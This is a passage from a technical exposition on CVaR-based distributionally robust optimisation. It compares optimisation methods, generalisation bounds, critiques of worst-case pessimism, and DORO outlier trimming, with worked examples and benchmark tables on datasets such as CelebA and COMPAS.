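| CVaR on the full training set at every step | N/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
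| Stochastic steps on θ and η together | 1/(α²ε²) | 10⁸ |
| Batch CVaR, no smoothness assumptions | 1/(αε⁴) | 10¹⁰ |
| Multilevel estimator | 1/(αε²) | 10⁶ |

The batch method also reaches 1/(αε²) under suitable smoothness conditions. Without them, its guarantee is poor because the batch must be very large to make the bias small.

The *multilevel* estimator gets the low bias of a large batch while usually drawing a small one. It first draws a random level J, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on up to a maximum, and then draws 2^J n₀ examples, where n₀ is a small base size. If g(S) is the batch CVaR gradient, S₀ the first n₀ examples, S the whole draw and S′ and S″ its two halves, the estimate is

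$$g(S_0) + \frac{1}{\Pr(J)}\Big[\,g(S) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(g(S') + g(S'')\big)\Big]$$

The bracket measures how much the gradient changes when the batch doubles. Dividing by the probability of the level makes up for how rarely the larger levels occur. The corrections for successive doublings add up, so on average the estimate equals the expected gradient of the largest batch. With n₀ = 10 and ten levels, the largest batch has 10,240 examples, but the average draw has only 110.

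Ignoring logarithmic factors, any method that learns from randomly drawn examples needs at least about 1/(αε²) of them in the worst case. The proof uses two distributions, one where a high-loss event has probability α + δ and one where it has probability α − δ. The best achievable CVaR differs between them by about δ/α, and telling them apart takes about α/δ² examples. Setting δ/α equal to ε gives 1/(αε²). Making α ten times smaller therefore requires about ten times as many examples for the same ε.

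The simple batch method did better in practice than its guarantee. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on neural network features in two experiments. One mixed the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST with 600 typed digits, at α = 0.02. The other used ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, at α = 0.1. On the digits, getting within 2% of the best CVaR took 115 passes over the data with batches of 500, and 1,035 when each step used the full training set. On ImageNet, it took 9 passes with batches and 245 with the full set. The multilevel estimator removed the bias but was so noisy that it converged much more slowly.

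Batches of 50 were enough for a good solution, even though the measured bias at small batch sizes was large, as the theory predicts. Levy and colleagues suggest that the bias may be nearly the same for all parameter values, which could explain the result because adding a constant to the objective doesn't change which parameters minimize it.

The benefits for the model itself were smaller. Across CVaR and two chi-square objectives, the loss on the worst group of digits was 17.5% to 27% lower than with ERM, but accuracy on that group improved only slightly. On the ten worst ImageNet classes, accuracy rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by roughly 1 point.

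### Drawing hard examples more often

Curi and colleagues address the shortage of tail examples by changing how training examples are drawn. In their algorithm, Ada-CVaR, a sampler acts as the adversary and learns which examples are hard. It keeps one score per training example, and all scores start equal. At each step, the sampler draws an example i with probability q_i, the learner takes an ordinary gradient step on that example, and the sampler multiplies the example's score by exp(s ℓ_i/q_i), where s is a step size. Dividing by q_i compensates for drawing some examples less often than others. The sampler converts scores into probabilities so that every q_i stays at or below the CVaR cap, 1/(αN). With 60,000 examples and α = 0.1, that cap is 1/6,000.

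Because hard examples are now sampled more often, their gradients don't have to be multiplied by 1/α. In Curi and colleagues' image experiments, Ada-CVaR reached 85% training accuracy in 7 passes over the data and ERM reached it in 9, while the threshold method never exceeded 70%.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than this suggests. The number of steps required grows roughly as N/ε², no better than using the full training set, because an example's loss is unknown until the sampler visits it. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can nearly solve a weighted ERM problem at each step. Levy and colleagues objected that the fast approximation used in practice had no convergence proof, and a later version of the paper by Curi and colleagues bounds the extra error at order 1/N. A similar method tried by Levy and colleagues beat their batch method on the digits, where fewer than 100 training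 examples remained misclassified, but clearly lost to it on ImageNet, where more than 100,000 did.

*Importance sampling* also draws hard examples more often, but reweights them so that the estimate stays correct on average. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) combines this method with a smoothed objective and uses the reweighted batches to test whether training has converged.

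### From the training sample to new data

Even a perfect optimiser only finds the model with the lowest CVaR on the training set. For losses between 0 and 1 and a finite set of candidate models, Curi and colleagues bound the gap between training CVaR and true CVaR by (1/α)√(log(2m/δ)/N), where m is the number of models and δ the allowed probability of failure. With α = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. This bound is too pessimistic for bounded convex losses, for which a single pass of the multilevel method over fresh data has an error of order 1/√(αN), which is 0.1 here before constants.

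The usual log loss has no upper limit, however, and a few enormous losses can dominate a tail average. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the average of ℓ^(1+λ) is at most M for some λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ allows heavier tails. Write r for λ/(1+λ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the model with the lowest training CVaR then satisfies

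$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{C_\lambda M^{1-r}}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta) + d\log N}{N}\right)^{r}$$

Here d measures how flexible the class of models is, and C_λ depends only on λ. Halving the error takes about four times the data at λ = 1, when the losses have finite variance, and about eight times at λ = 0.5. A lower bound with the same dependence on α and the same exponent shows that no other learning method can do substantially better under these assumptions. For a large neural network, d usually exceeds N, so we can use the result to understand how the error scales but not to predict how large it will be.

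Corrupted data add an error that doesn't shrink with N. Mulumudi and colleagues split the sample into blocks, cap the extreme losses in each block and take the median of the block averages. If a share c of the examples is corrupt, the corruption adds an error of order (1/α)(Mc)^(λ/(1+λ)) to their estimate. With finite variance (λ = 1), cutting the corruption to a quarter halves this term. The method is impractical for models with many parameters, so the result only describes what is statistically possible.

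Even a good estimate of CVaR doesn't guarantee a stable choice of model. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a heavy-tailed problem with two models, one strictly better than the other, in which changing one observation can reverse the choice. The probability of drawing such a fragile sample falls only about as fast as N^(−λ). The value-at-risk threshold can also move a long way after a tiny change in the distribution if few losses lie near it.

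### An accurate estimate of a badly chosen worst case

All these errors concern how well the learner estimates and minimises CVaR. Whether CVaR is the right thing to minimise is a separate matter. For a group g, let θ̂ be the trained model and θ* the model with the lowest true CVaR. The group's excess risk splits into two parts:

$$R_g(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta R_g(\theta) = \big[R_g(\hat\theta) - R_g(\theta^*)\big] + \big[R_g(\theta^*) - \min_\theta R_g(\theta)\big]$$

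More data and better optimisation can reduce the first bracket. The second depends on the uncertainty set and does not change with sample size. In the bird photograph example, CVaR ranked model A above model B, even though model B does far better on the rare group. The ranking would be the same with a million photographs if the error rates did not change.

An uncertainty set that is too loose makes the objective useless. If the adversary may replace a share c of the distribution with anything, the worst-case loss is (1 − c) times the ordinary average plus c times the largest possible loss. When losses are unbounded, this can be infinite for every model, so it can't be used to rank them. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) keeps the worst-case loss finite by learning a region that holds most of the data, considering contamination only inside it, and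 bounding the contribution from outside separately. CVaR stays finite whenever the average loss is finite, because its adversary can only reweight the data. For non-negative losses, CVaR is at most 1/α times the mean.

But a poor model can still score best on a finite objective. Curi and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on Adult, a census dataset used to predict income. The threshold method reached a test CVaR of 0.70, far below the 1.95 of Ada-CVaR and the 3.13 of ERM, but its accuracy was only 71%, against 85% for the other two. It gave the two labels nearly equal probabilities, which produces a log loss of about ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on every example and so avoids any large loss. Curi and colleagues attribute the threshold method's failures mainly to noisy gradients, but on Adult it achieved the lowest CVaR of the three. More census records would make these estimates more precise,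 but the nearly uninformative classifier would still have the lowest CVaR.

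## What it means for a worst-case objective to be too pessimistic

On the census data, the model with the lowest CVaR predicted nearly even odds for almost everyone and classified fewer incomes correctly than the ordinarily trained model. Researchers call such a result too pessimistic or too conservative, but they use these words for several different faults, and a model can have one without the others.

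### An adversary that can pick any examples

Most of the faults arise because the CVaR adversary is *unconstrained*, meaning that it is free to choose which examples receive weight. The cap of 1/α and the mean weight of 1 limit only how much weight it moves. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, trace the pessimism of DRO partly to this freedom, because nothing ties the weights of different examples together. Two photographs of the same species in front of the same forest can get weights of 0 and 1/α. The weights can also depend on the label y, so the adversary can choose them after seeing how an uncertain outcome turned out.

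With 1,000 people and α = 0.1, the adversary can choose among about 6 × 10¹³⁹ sets of 100 people. If we instead define groups using 20 yes-or-no facts about each person, where a group can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, there are only 3²⁰ groups, or about 3.5 billion.

CVaR depends only on the list of losses, because the rules don't refer to who the people are. If we shuffled the losses among the 1,000 people, the CVaR would stay the same, but every real group's error rate could change.

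### Four faults under one name

Suppose a model has an error rate of 30% on a minority of 100 people and 10% on a majority of 900. It then makes 30 + 90 = 120 errors. With zero-one loss and α = 0.1, the adversary chooses the 100 people with the highest loss. It can choose all of them from the 120 the model gets wrong, so the error rate on the chosen set is 100%, compared with 30% for the worst real group.

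The same 120 errors could fall in other ways, and CVaR would not register the difference:

| Errors in the minority | Errors in the majority | Error rate of the worse group | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 108 | 12% | 100% |
| 30 | 90 | 30% | 100% |
| 100 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

With zero-one loss and an overall error rate e, CVaR is the smaller of 1 and e/α. For CVaR to fall to 30%, the model could make only 30 errors in total.

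A worst-case bound can lie far above the risk of any real group without doing harm, as long as it rises and falls with the risk we care about, because the learner can still use it to choose between models. In this example, CVaR can stay the same when that risk falls. If a model cut the minority's errors from 30 to 10, the minority's error rate would fall to 10%, the same as the majority's. But the model would still make 100 errors in total, so its CVaR would still be 100%.

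Another criticism is that the adversary puts its weight on noise. If it picks 100 of the 120 errors at random, an average of 75 come from the majority, and some of these may be due to chance. Suppose that 10% of the people with a certain criminal record reoffend. The best prediction is that none of them will, so even the best model that uses only these records is wrong about the 10% who do. Wrong labels are the extreme case, because the model has a high loss on them when its prediction is right.

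Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, distinguish a high *observed* loss, which may be due to chance, from a high *expected* loss, which averages over the possible outcomes for the same features. They illustrate the difference by fitting a line through the origin with absolute-error loss. For 85% of the points, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and y is x plus standard normal noise. For the other 15%, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and y is −x with no noise.

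The line y = x fits the majority as well as the noise allows. Its average error is 0.80 on the majority and 1.00 on the minority. At α = 0.15, its CVaR, the average error on the worst 15% of points, is about 1.89, and three quarters of those points belong to the noisy majority. If the adversary could select points only by their x values, the worst 15% would have an average error of about 1.16. Most of the gap between the minority's average error and the CVaR therefore comes from selecting points by their noise.

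Critics also complain that CVaR lowers average accuracy without any benefit. DRO accepts a lower average in exchange for robustness, so the drop is a fault only if no real group gains, or if another method could protect the same groups with a smaller drop. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that conservatism is hard to defend unless someone measures the robustness gained. Their measure, *worst-case sensitivity*, is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as the uncertainty set begins to grow from the training distribution alone. For smooth f-divergences, it is the standard deviation of the losses. By plotting average loss against sensitivity for different radii, a user can see where extra robustness requires a large increase in average loss.

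For the 1,000 people, this measure depends heavily on whether the adversary reweights individuals or groups. The standard deviation is about 0.32 for individual errors but only 0.06 for group error rates weighted by group size. Differences between the two groups account for about 3% of the variance in the errors, so an adversary that reweights individuals raises the loss almost entirely by exploiting variation within the groups. However, sensitivity describes small uncertainty sets, and the set at α = 0.1 is already large, since it allows weights of up to 10.

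Hu and colleagues use "too pessimistic" to describe another result, that under zero-one loss an f-divergence adversary leads the learner to the same classifier as ERM if the worst-case loss is below 1. The census classifier had nearly the opposite problem, since its predictions were very different from ERM's.

### Do real shifts follow describable groups?

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* argues against the unconstrained adversary. It assumes that the shifts a model will face change the proportions of groups that a few simple features can describe, such as the background of a photograph. The examples with the highest losses often share no such feature and form a contrived group. Protecting them uses up capacity the model needs for real groups, so we should restrict the adversary to groups with a simple description.

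The usual benchmarks can't show whether real shifts have this form, because their creators defined the groups by simple features, such as backgrounds or identities. Worst-group accuracy on these datasets measures performance only on those groups.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduces JTT, a method that trains an ordinary model for a limited time, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and then trains a final model with extra weight on this fixed set. On Waterbirds, replacing every example in the set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to about 86%. Instead removing all the waterbirds on water from the set lowered it to 80.7%. The number of examples from each group mattered, but which examples they were hardly did. At least on Waterbirds, an adversary gains little from being able to tell individual photographs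 within a group apart.

The groups can also be finer than the ones a benchmark lists. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tests methods on CivilComments with 72 groups, made up of the original 16 and every combination of two identities and a toxicity label. With the added groups, ERM's worst-group accuracy falls from 57.2% to 52.8%, and CVaR's from 60.2% to 56.5%. Group DRO, whose adversary may only change the proportions of groups labelled in advance, falls from 70.0% to 63.0%. Its lead over CVaR shrinks from 9.8 points to 6.5, so a list of simple groups still helps with combinations that aren't on it, but less.

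The assumption of simple groups is more convincing for backgrounds in photographs than for data about people, such as criminal records. Records used to predict reoffending may include the type of crime but not a person's income or location. Duchi and colleagues warn that the relation between the recorded features and the outcome is then likely to differ between racial groups. A group can be real and easy for a person to describe, yet leave little trace in the recorded features. A model's errors on that group would then look like noise to an adversary limited to those features.

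### Is the worst set contrived?

Liu and colleagues trained a model with CVaR and tracked which examples were in the α fraction with the highest loss during training. They chose the α that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and defined the worst group as the one where ERM had the lowest test accuracy.

On Waterbirds, the chosen α was 0.2, and the worst group was waterbirds on land. At some points in training, the tail contained only about 20% of this group, no more than a random fifth of the images would be expected to contain. JTT's fixed set contained 87.5% of the group. Liu and colleagues also report that the group made up between 1% and 10% of the tail and 19% of JTT's set. This comparison is less informative, because the tail was so large that all 56 waterbirds on land would have made up only about 6% of it. The reported upper figure of 10% is therefore hard to explain.

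On CelebA, the chosen α was 0.00852, which is the share of blond men in the training set, so the tail was exactly large enough to hold all of them. It held only 13% of them, and the rest of the tail came from other groups, although blond men were still about 15 times as common in the tail as in the training set. JTT's set contained nearly 95% of the blond men, but it was about ten times as large as the tail. On MultiNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the worst group's presence in the CVaR tail declined steadily during training.

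But examples outside the worst group can still come from a real group rather than a contrived set. In the same experiments, ERM was 72.6% accurate on waterbirds on land, the worst group, and 73.3% accurate on landbirds on water. A tail full of landbirds on water would miss the worst group but still be a real group on which the model does badly. So these measurements show that the CVaR tail often differs from the worst group, but not how much of the rest of the tail is contrived.

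The tail also changes a great deal during training, which may be a separate problem. Liu and colleagues tested this by updating JTT's set of misclassified examples while the final model trained. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs (passes over the training data), 72.1% with one every 20, and 77.1% with one every 10. They retuned the other settings each time. CVaR reselects its examples at every step, so some of its weakness may come from the constant reselection, regardless of what the examples have in common.

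### What the protection costs

The last premise of the argument is that protecting a contrived set makes the model worse on real groups. The table shows mean test accuracies over five runs from *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*. In FMoW, the model identifies land use in satellite images, and the worst group is a region of the world. In Camelyon17, the model detects tumours in tissue slides.

| Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, CVaR | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, CVaR |
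|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.1% | 96.3% | 71.0% | 75.5% |
| CelebA | 95.4% | 82.2% | 46.9% | 64.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.3% | 92.3% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| FMoW | 53.3% | 51.5% | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 70.6% | 66.8% | not reported | not reported |

On the first three datasets, CVaR improved worst-group accuracy over ERM, so by that comparison the premise fails there. Liu and colleagues report almost the same figures for these datasets, but this agreement is weak support because the later paper reused their code and many of their settings. On MultiNLI, Liu and colleagues found practically no gain in worst-group accuracy (67.9% for ERM and 68.0% for CVaR). In both papers, the researchers tuned the methods with group labels on the validation data, so they used some knowledge of the groups to get the gains.

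CVaR greatly lowers average accuracy on CelebA. On 10,000 photographs with the training set's proportions, it makes about 1,320 more errors than ERM. About 85 of these photographs show blond men. If blond men are the worst group for both models, CVaR classifies only about 15 more of them correctly than ERM does.

In the same comparison, JTT reached an average accuracy of 87.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 81.3% on CelebA, beating CVaR on both measures without group labels in the training set. Group DRO, which needs those labels, reached 92.3% and 88.4%. A large part of the average accuracy that CVaR gave up on CelebA was therefore not needed to protect blond men. The evidence from Waterbirds is more mixed. JTT's worst-group accuracy of 86.6% was higher than CVaR's, but its average of 93.2% was lower.

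On FMoW, CVaR did worse than ERM both on average and in the worst region. It also had a lower average on Camelyon17, but results there varied so much between runs that the 3.8-point difference is less than twice its standard error. Neither dataset is a good test of pessimism, because FMoW tests on images from later years and Camelyon17 on slides from different hospitals, and reweighting the training data cannot supply either. Group DRO also trailed ERM on both datasets, and it scored 30.4% in FMoW's worst region, even lower than CVaR.

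The clearest cases of giving something up for no benefit come from Hu and colleagues, who used a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5 instead of CVaR. That radius is large enough to move all the weight onto about 61% of the data, spread evenly. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets and measured both the ordinary error and the error after an adversary limited to the same radius had changed the proportions of whole groups. The groups were classes on all eight datasets, and four datasets were also tested with subcategories within the classes, which makes 12 comparisons with ERM.

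Training against the unconstrained adversary gave a higher mean ordinary error than ERM in all 12 experiments. The error under group shift was also higher in nine, the same in one and lower in two, so in most experiments real groups were less well protected. On the letter dataset, with subcategories as the groups, ordinary error rose from 17.5% to 28.0% and error under group shift from 52.1% to 60.1%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the unconstrained method was too sensitive to outliers.

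### The case for covering every subset

The main argument for the unconstrained adversary is that nobody has to name a group. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), by John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong, describes CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α. A subpopulation here is any distribution Q that we can split off as a share α of the training distribution P. CVaR caps dQ/dP at 1/α, so removing that share never leaves a negative probability. Every weighting the adversary can choose is therefore a subpopulation, including the 100 errors in the 1,000-person example. The disagreement is about whether a set of people deserves protection when they have nothing in common except that the model gets them wrong.

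Training can't always rely on a list of groups to protect, because the data needed to identify them may be unavailable. Duchi and colleagues note that lenders in the United States may not ask loan applicants about their race, except to demonstrate compliance with anti-discrimination rules. Defining groups by a rule about which features count as simple also excludes some people. CVaR needs neither a list nor such a rule, because it covers every group of at least a chosen size.

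This guarantee is stronger when the model makes fewer errors. If a model makes 10 errors on the 1,000 people, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10%, so no group of 100 or more can have a higher error rate, however we define the groups. With 120 errors, CVaR is 100% and the guarantee rules out nothing. On CelebA, the ERM model in the table is wrong on 4.6% of the photographs, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training set. The model's overall error rate would have to fall to about 0.43% before CVaR with zero-one loss could guarantee even 50% accuracy for a group of that size.

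## Mislabelled examples, outliers and the fix of discarding the highest losses

A wrong label produces a high loss that training should not try to reduce, but the CVaR adversary weights examples only by their loss, so it cannot separate mislabelled examples from those of a neglected group. The problem grows as the model improves, because a better model assigns a lower probability to the wrong label, which raises the loss.

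### Why wrong labels attract the weight

Suppose a classifier gives probability p to the correct one of two labels. Its log loss is −ln p if the example is labelled correctly and −ln(1 − p) if it is mislabelled. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss on a correctly labelled example from 0.105 to 0.010 but raises the loss on a mislabelled one from 2.303 to 4.605.

Take 1,000 training examples: 900 from a majority, 60 from a minority, and 40 that look like majority examples but have the wrong label. A good classifier might have these losses:

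| Examples | Number | Probability of the recorded label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Minority | 60 | 0.75 | 0.288 |
| Mislabelled | 40 | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The average loss is 0.204. To protect the minority, we set α to its share of the data, 0.06, so the tail holds 60 examples. If these were the minority, CVaR would be 0.288. But the 40 mislabelled examples have higher losses and enter the tail first, which leaves room for only 20 minority examples:

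$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.06} = \frac{40 \times 2.303 + 20 \times 0.288}{60} \approx 1.63$$

A classifier that always predicts 50:50, much like the one CVaR training produced on the census data, has a loss of 0.693 on every example. Its average loss is more than three times that of the good classifier. But its CVaR is also 0.693, less than half the good classifier's 1.63, so CVaR training selects it even though it has learned nothing.

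In fact, no classifier can do better here unless it can tell the mislabelled examples from the rest of the majority. Otherwise it has to use the same p for all 940 of them. Raising p above 0.5 increases the loss on the mislabelled examples, which fill two thirds of the tail, by more than it reduces the loss on the remaining third. Lowering p below 0.5 fills the tail with majority examples whose loss exceeds 0.693. More generally, if a share m of the data has wrong labels and the minority's losses stay below the tail, the value of p that minimises CVaR is

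$$p = \max\Big\{\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \frac{m}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

CVaR training treats a noise rate of m as if it were m/α. With 4% wrong labels and α = 0.1, the model is therefore only 60% confident in the majority label, compared with about 96% under ERM.

A large network can also lower its training CVaR by memorising the 40 wrong labels, but this does not improve its predictions on new data.

### Removing the hardest examples from COMPAS

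Zhai and colleagues tested whether such examples explain the poor results of DRO on real data. On COMPAS, they trained a two-layer network with ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO. Both DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The DRO losses on the training and test data fell steadily, so the optimiser was working, and the researchers looked for the cause in the data.

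They trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and started again with a new model on the remaining examples. Five such rounds removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods became stable and accurate. The researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. This hardly affected ERM but made both DRO methods unstable again and much less accurate.

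The first half of this experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a high loss doesn't show that a label is wrong. ERM misclassifies about 31% of people in the COMPAS test set. If its training error is similar, it misclassifies about 1,550 people in the training set, and the 1,000 removed examples could all be people who behaved differently from others with similar records. Removing them makes the task easier for any method. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss some outliers and remove some good examples.

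The flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers knew that these labels were wrong. The formula for p may also explain why accuracy became unstable. Zhai and colleagues used α = 0.5 for CVaR on COMPAS in their main comparison. At that α, with 20% label noise and otherwise predictable data, the best p is 0.6 under CVaR and 0.8 under ERM. Both are on the correct side of 0.5, but a prediction as close to 0.5 as 0.6 can cross it after a small change in the parameters.

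### DORO: trimming before taking the worst case

The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose is DORO, which stands for distributional and outlier robust optimization. It discards the examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. The method assumes a standard model of corrupted data, due to the statistician Peter Huber:

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\epsilon)\,P + \epsilon\,\tilde P$$

P is the clean distribution, P̃ is an arbitrary distribution of outliers, and ε is their share, which is below one half. The learner draws its examples from P_train but wants a model with a low worst-group risk under P. Since it doesn't know which examples are outliers, DORO considers every way of removing an ε share of the data and takes the most favourable one:

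$$R_{\epsilon}(\theta) = \inf_{P'} \Big\{ \max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P')\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \;:\; P_{\text{train}} = (1-\epsilon)P' + \epsilon \tilde P' \text{ for some } \tilde P' \Big\}$$

In terms of the game, a helper removes a share ε of the data before the adversary chooses its weights. The helper wants the worst-case loss to be as small as possible, so it removes the highest losses. For CVaR and a continuous distribution of losses, this gives

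$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\epsilon)}\int_{\epsilon}^{\epsilon+\alpha(1-\epsilon)} \mathrm{VaR}_u(\ell)\,du$$

This is the average over a band of losses that starts just below the discarded ones. With ε = 0 it is ordinary CVaR.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of n examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the losses and drop the largest ⌊εn⌋.
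3. Find the threshold η that minimises the CVaR or chi-square objective on the remaining examples.
4. Holding η fixed, take one gradient step on that objective.

On CelebA, the CVaR version used batches of 400 with ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2. It dropped the two examples with the highest losses from each batch and trained on roughly the next 80. On COMPAS, with batches of 128, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5, it dropped the top 25, about a fifth of each batch, and trained on about the next 52.

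DORO repeats the trimming with the current parameters, so an example dropped in one epoch can return in the next. The COMPAS procedure removed examples permanently and needed a new model for each round. DORO also works when data arrive one batch at a time.

In the 1,000-point example, trimming with ε = 0.04 removes exactly the 40 mislabelled examples. The tail then consists of minority examples, and the good classifier's risk falls from 1.63 to 0.288. The 50:50 classifier's risk stays at 0.693, so minimising the objective now selects the good classifier.

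### How much error the outliers can still cause

Even with unlimited training data, some error remains because the learner doesn't know which examples are outliers. Zhai and colleagues bound it using the moments of the loss, which limit how heavy its tail can be. Let θ̂ be the model with the lowest DORO risk, and let σ_2k be the 2k-th root of the mean of its loss raised to the power 2k, under the clean distribution. For non-negative losses, their proof gives

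$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta; P) - \inf_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta; P) \;\le\; \frac{2k}{2k-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{2k}}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\right)^{1-\frac{1}{2k}}$$

With k = 1, the loss only needs a finite second moment, and the error shrinks like √ε. At α = 0.2 and ε = 0.005, the bound is about 0.71σ₂. A finite fourth moment (k = 2) improves it to about 0.13σ₄. For chi-square DRO, the result requires k > 1, and the error is of order ε^(1/2 − 1/(2k)). This rate is slower because chi-square DRO gives extreme losses more weight. With k = 2, halving the bound requires cutting contamination by a factor of about 2.5 for CVaR and 16 for chi-square DRO.

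The learner can set ε above the true share of outliers, and the bound still holds with the larger ε. A mixture with 1% outliers is also a mixture with 2% outliers in which half of the supposed outliers are clean examples. However, these results describe the exact minimiser of the DORO risk, which Zhai and colleagues note is generally hard to find for neural networks.

No other method can have a better dependence on ε under the same assumptions. The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. The learner must choose between a cautious model with loss Δ on every example and a bold model with loss M on a share ε of the data and 0 on the rest. Take ε = 0.01, α = 0.1, M = 10 and Δ = 0.5:

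| What the 1% with loss 10 really are | CVaR of the bold model | CVaR of the cautious model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real part of the population | 1.0 | 0.5 | Cautious |
| Outliers | 0 | 0.5 | Bold |

The training distribution is the same in both cases, so the learner cannot determine which row applies, whatever algorithm it uses and however much data it has. Whichever model it picks, the model's CVaR is 0.5 too high in one of the two cases.

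Hashimoto and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers, and Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a positive answer. Their lower bound shows how limited that answer has to be, since the guarantee only bounds the harm from mistaking a rare group for noise.

For individual groups, this cost can be high. If the loss has second moment at most σ² for every model and α is the share of the smallest group, then

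$$\max_g R_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max\Big\{\,3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}(\theta),\;\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}\,\Big\}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the risk of any such group by σ/√α, without any training method. The right-hand term is smaller than this only if ε/(1 − ε) is below α/9, so the theorem improves on the Cauchy–Schwarz bound only when outliers are less than about a ninth as common as the smallest group. On CelebA, blond men are 0.85% of the training data, so ε would have to be below about 0.1%. The experiments use an ε of 0.5%, for which the theorem's bound is never below 25σ, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is about 11σ.

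### Results on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues compared five methods and tuned α and ε to maximise worst-group accuracy. They also used group labels on the validation data to choose the best model from each run. The table gives mean test accuracies in per cent, over ten runs on COMPAS and CelebA and five on CivilComments.

| Method | COMPAS average | COMPAS worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group | CivilComments average | CivilComments worst group |
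|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.6 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons. The clearest gain was for CVaR on CelebA, where average accuracy rose by 10 points and worst-group accuracy by almost 6. But trimming lowered the average accuracy of chi-square DRO on CelebA from 83.9% to 82.2%, so the paper's claim that DORO consistently improves both measures isn't quite right.

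Several of the gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. On CelebA, trimming raised the worst-group accuracy of chi-square DRO from 67.8 ± 3.2 to 68.3 ± 1.8 (95% confidence intervals). On CivilComments, it raised that of CVaR from 63.9 ± 4.4 to 68.0 ± 2.1. The intervals overlap in both cases. On COMPAS the intervals are narrow, but DORO beats ordinary ERM by only 0.3 to 0.4 points in the worst group.

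The average accuracy gain on CelebA is large, but it compares methods tuned to different tail fractions, α = 0.1 for CVaR and α = 0.2 for CVaR with DORO. At α = 0.2, CVaR without trimming reaches an average accuracy of 95.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 49.9%. Trimming at this α raises worst-group accuracy by 22 points but lowers the average by 2.6 points. If trimming only removed harmful noise, we would expect both to rise. Part of the difference may come from the choice of epoch, since the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy may not have a high average.

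That choice matters a lot because accuracy varies widely during training. The next table shows the standard deviation of test accuracy across the 30 epochs on CelebA, in percentage points. Each pair of methods uses the same α, and DORO uses ε = 0.01.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR with DORO | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Chi-square DRO | 8.9 | 19.1 |
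| Chi-square with DORO | 1.6 | 13.0 |

DORO removes most of the variation in average accuracy but much less of the variation in worst-group accuracy, where the variation is still at least 1.5 times as large as with ERM. Outliers can therefore explain only part of the instability. DORO still constantly reselects the tail examples, and updating the selected set too often hurt JTT on Waterbirds.

### When the discarded examples are the minority

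The 1,000-point example shows what happens when ε is wrong. The table gives the DORO risks at α = 0.06 for the good classifier and a neglectful one, which is the same except that it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.25 on the minority, a loss of 1.386.

| ε | Good classifier | Neglectful classifier | Always 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 1.70 | 0.69 |
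| 0.04 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
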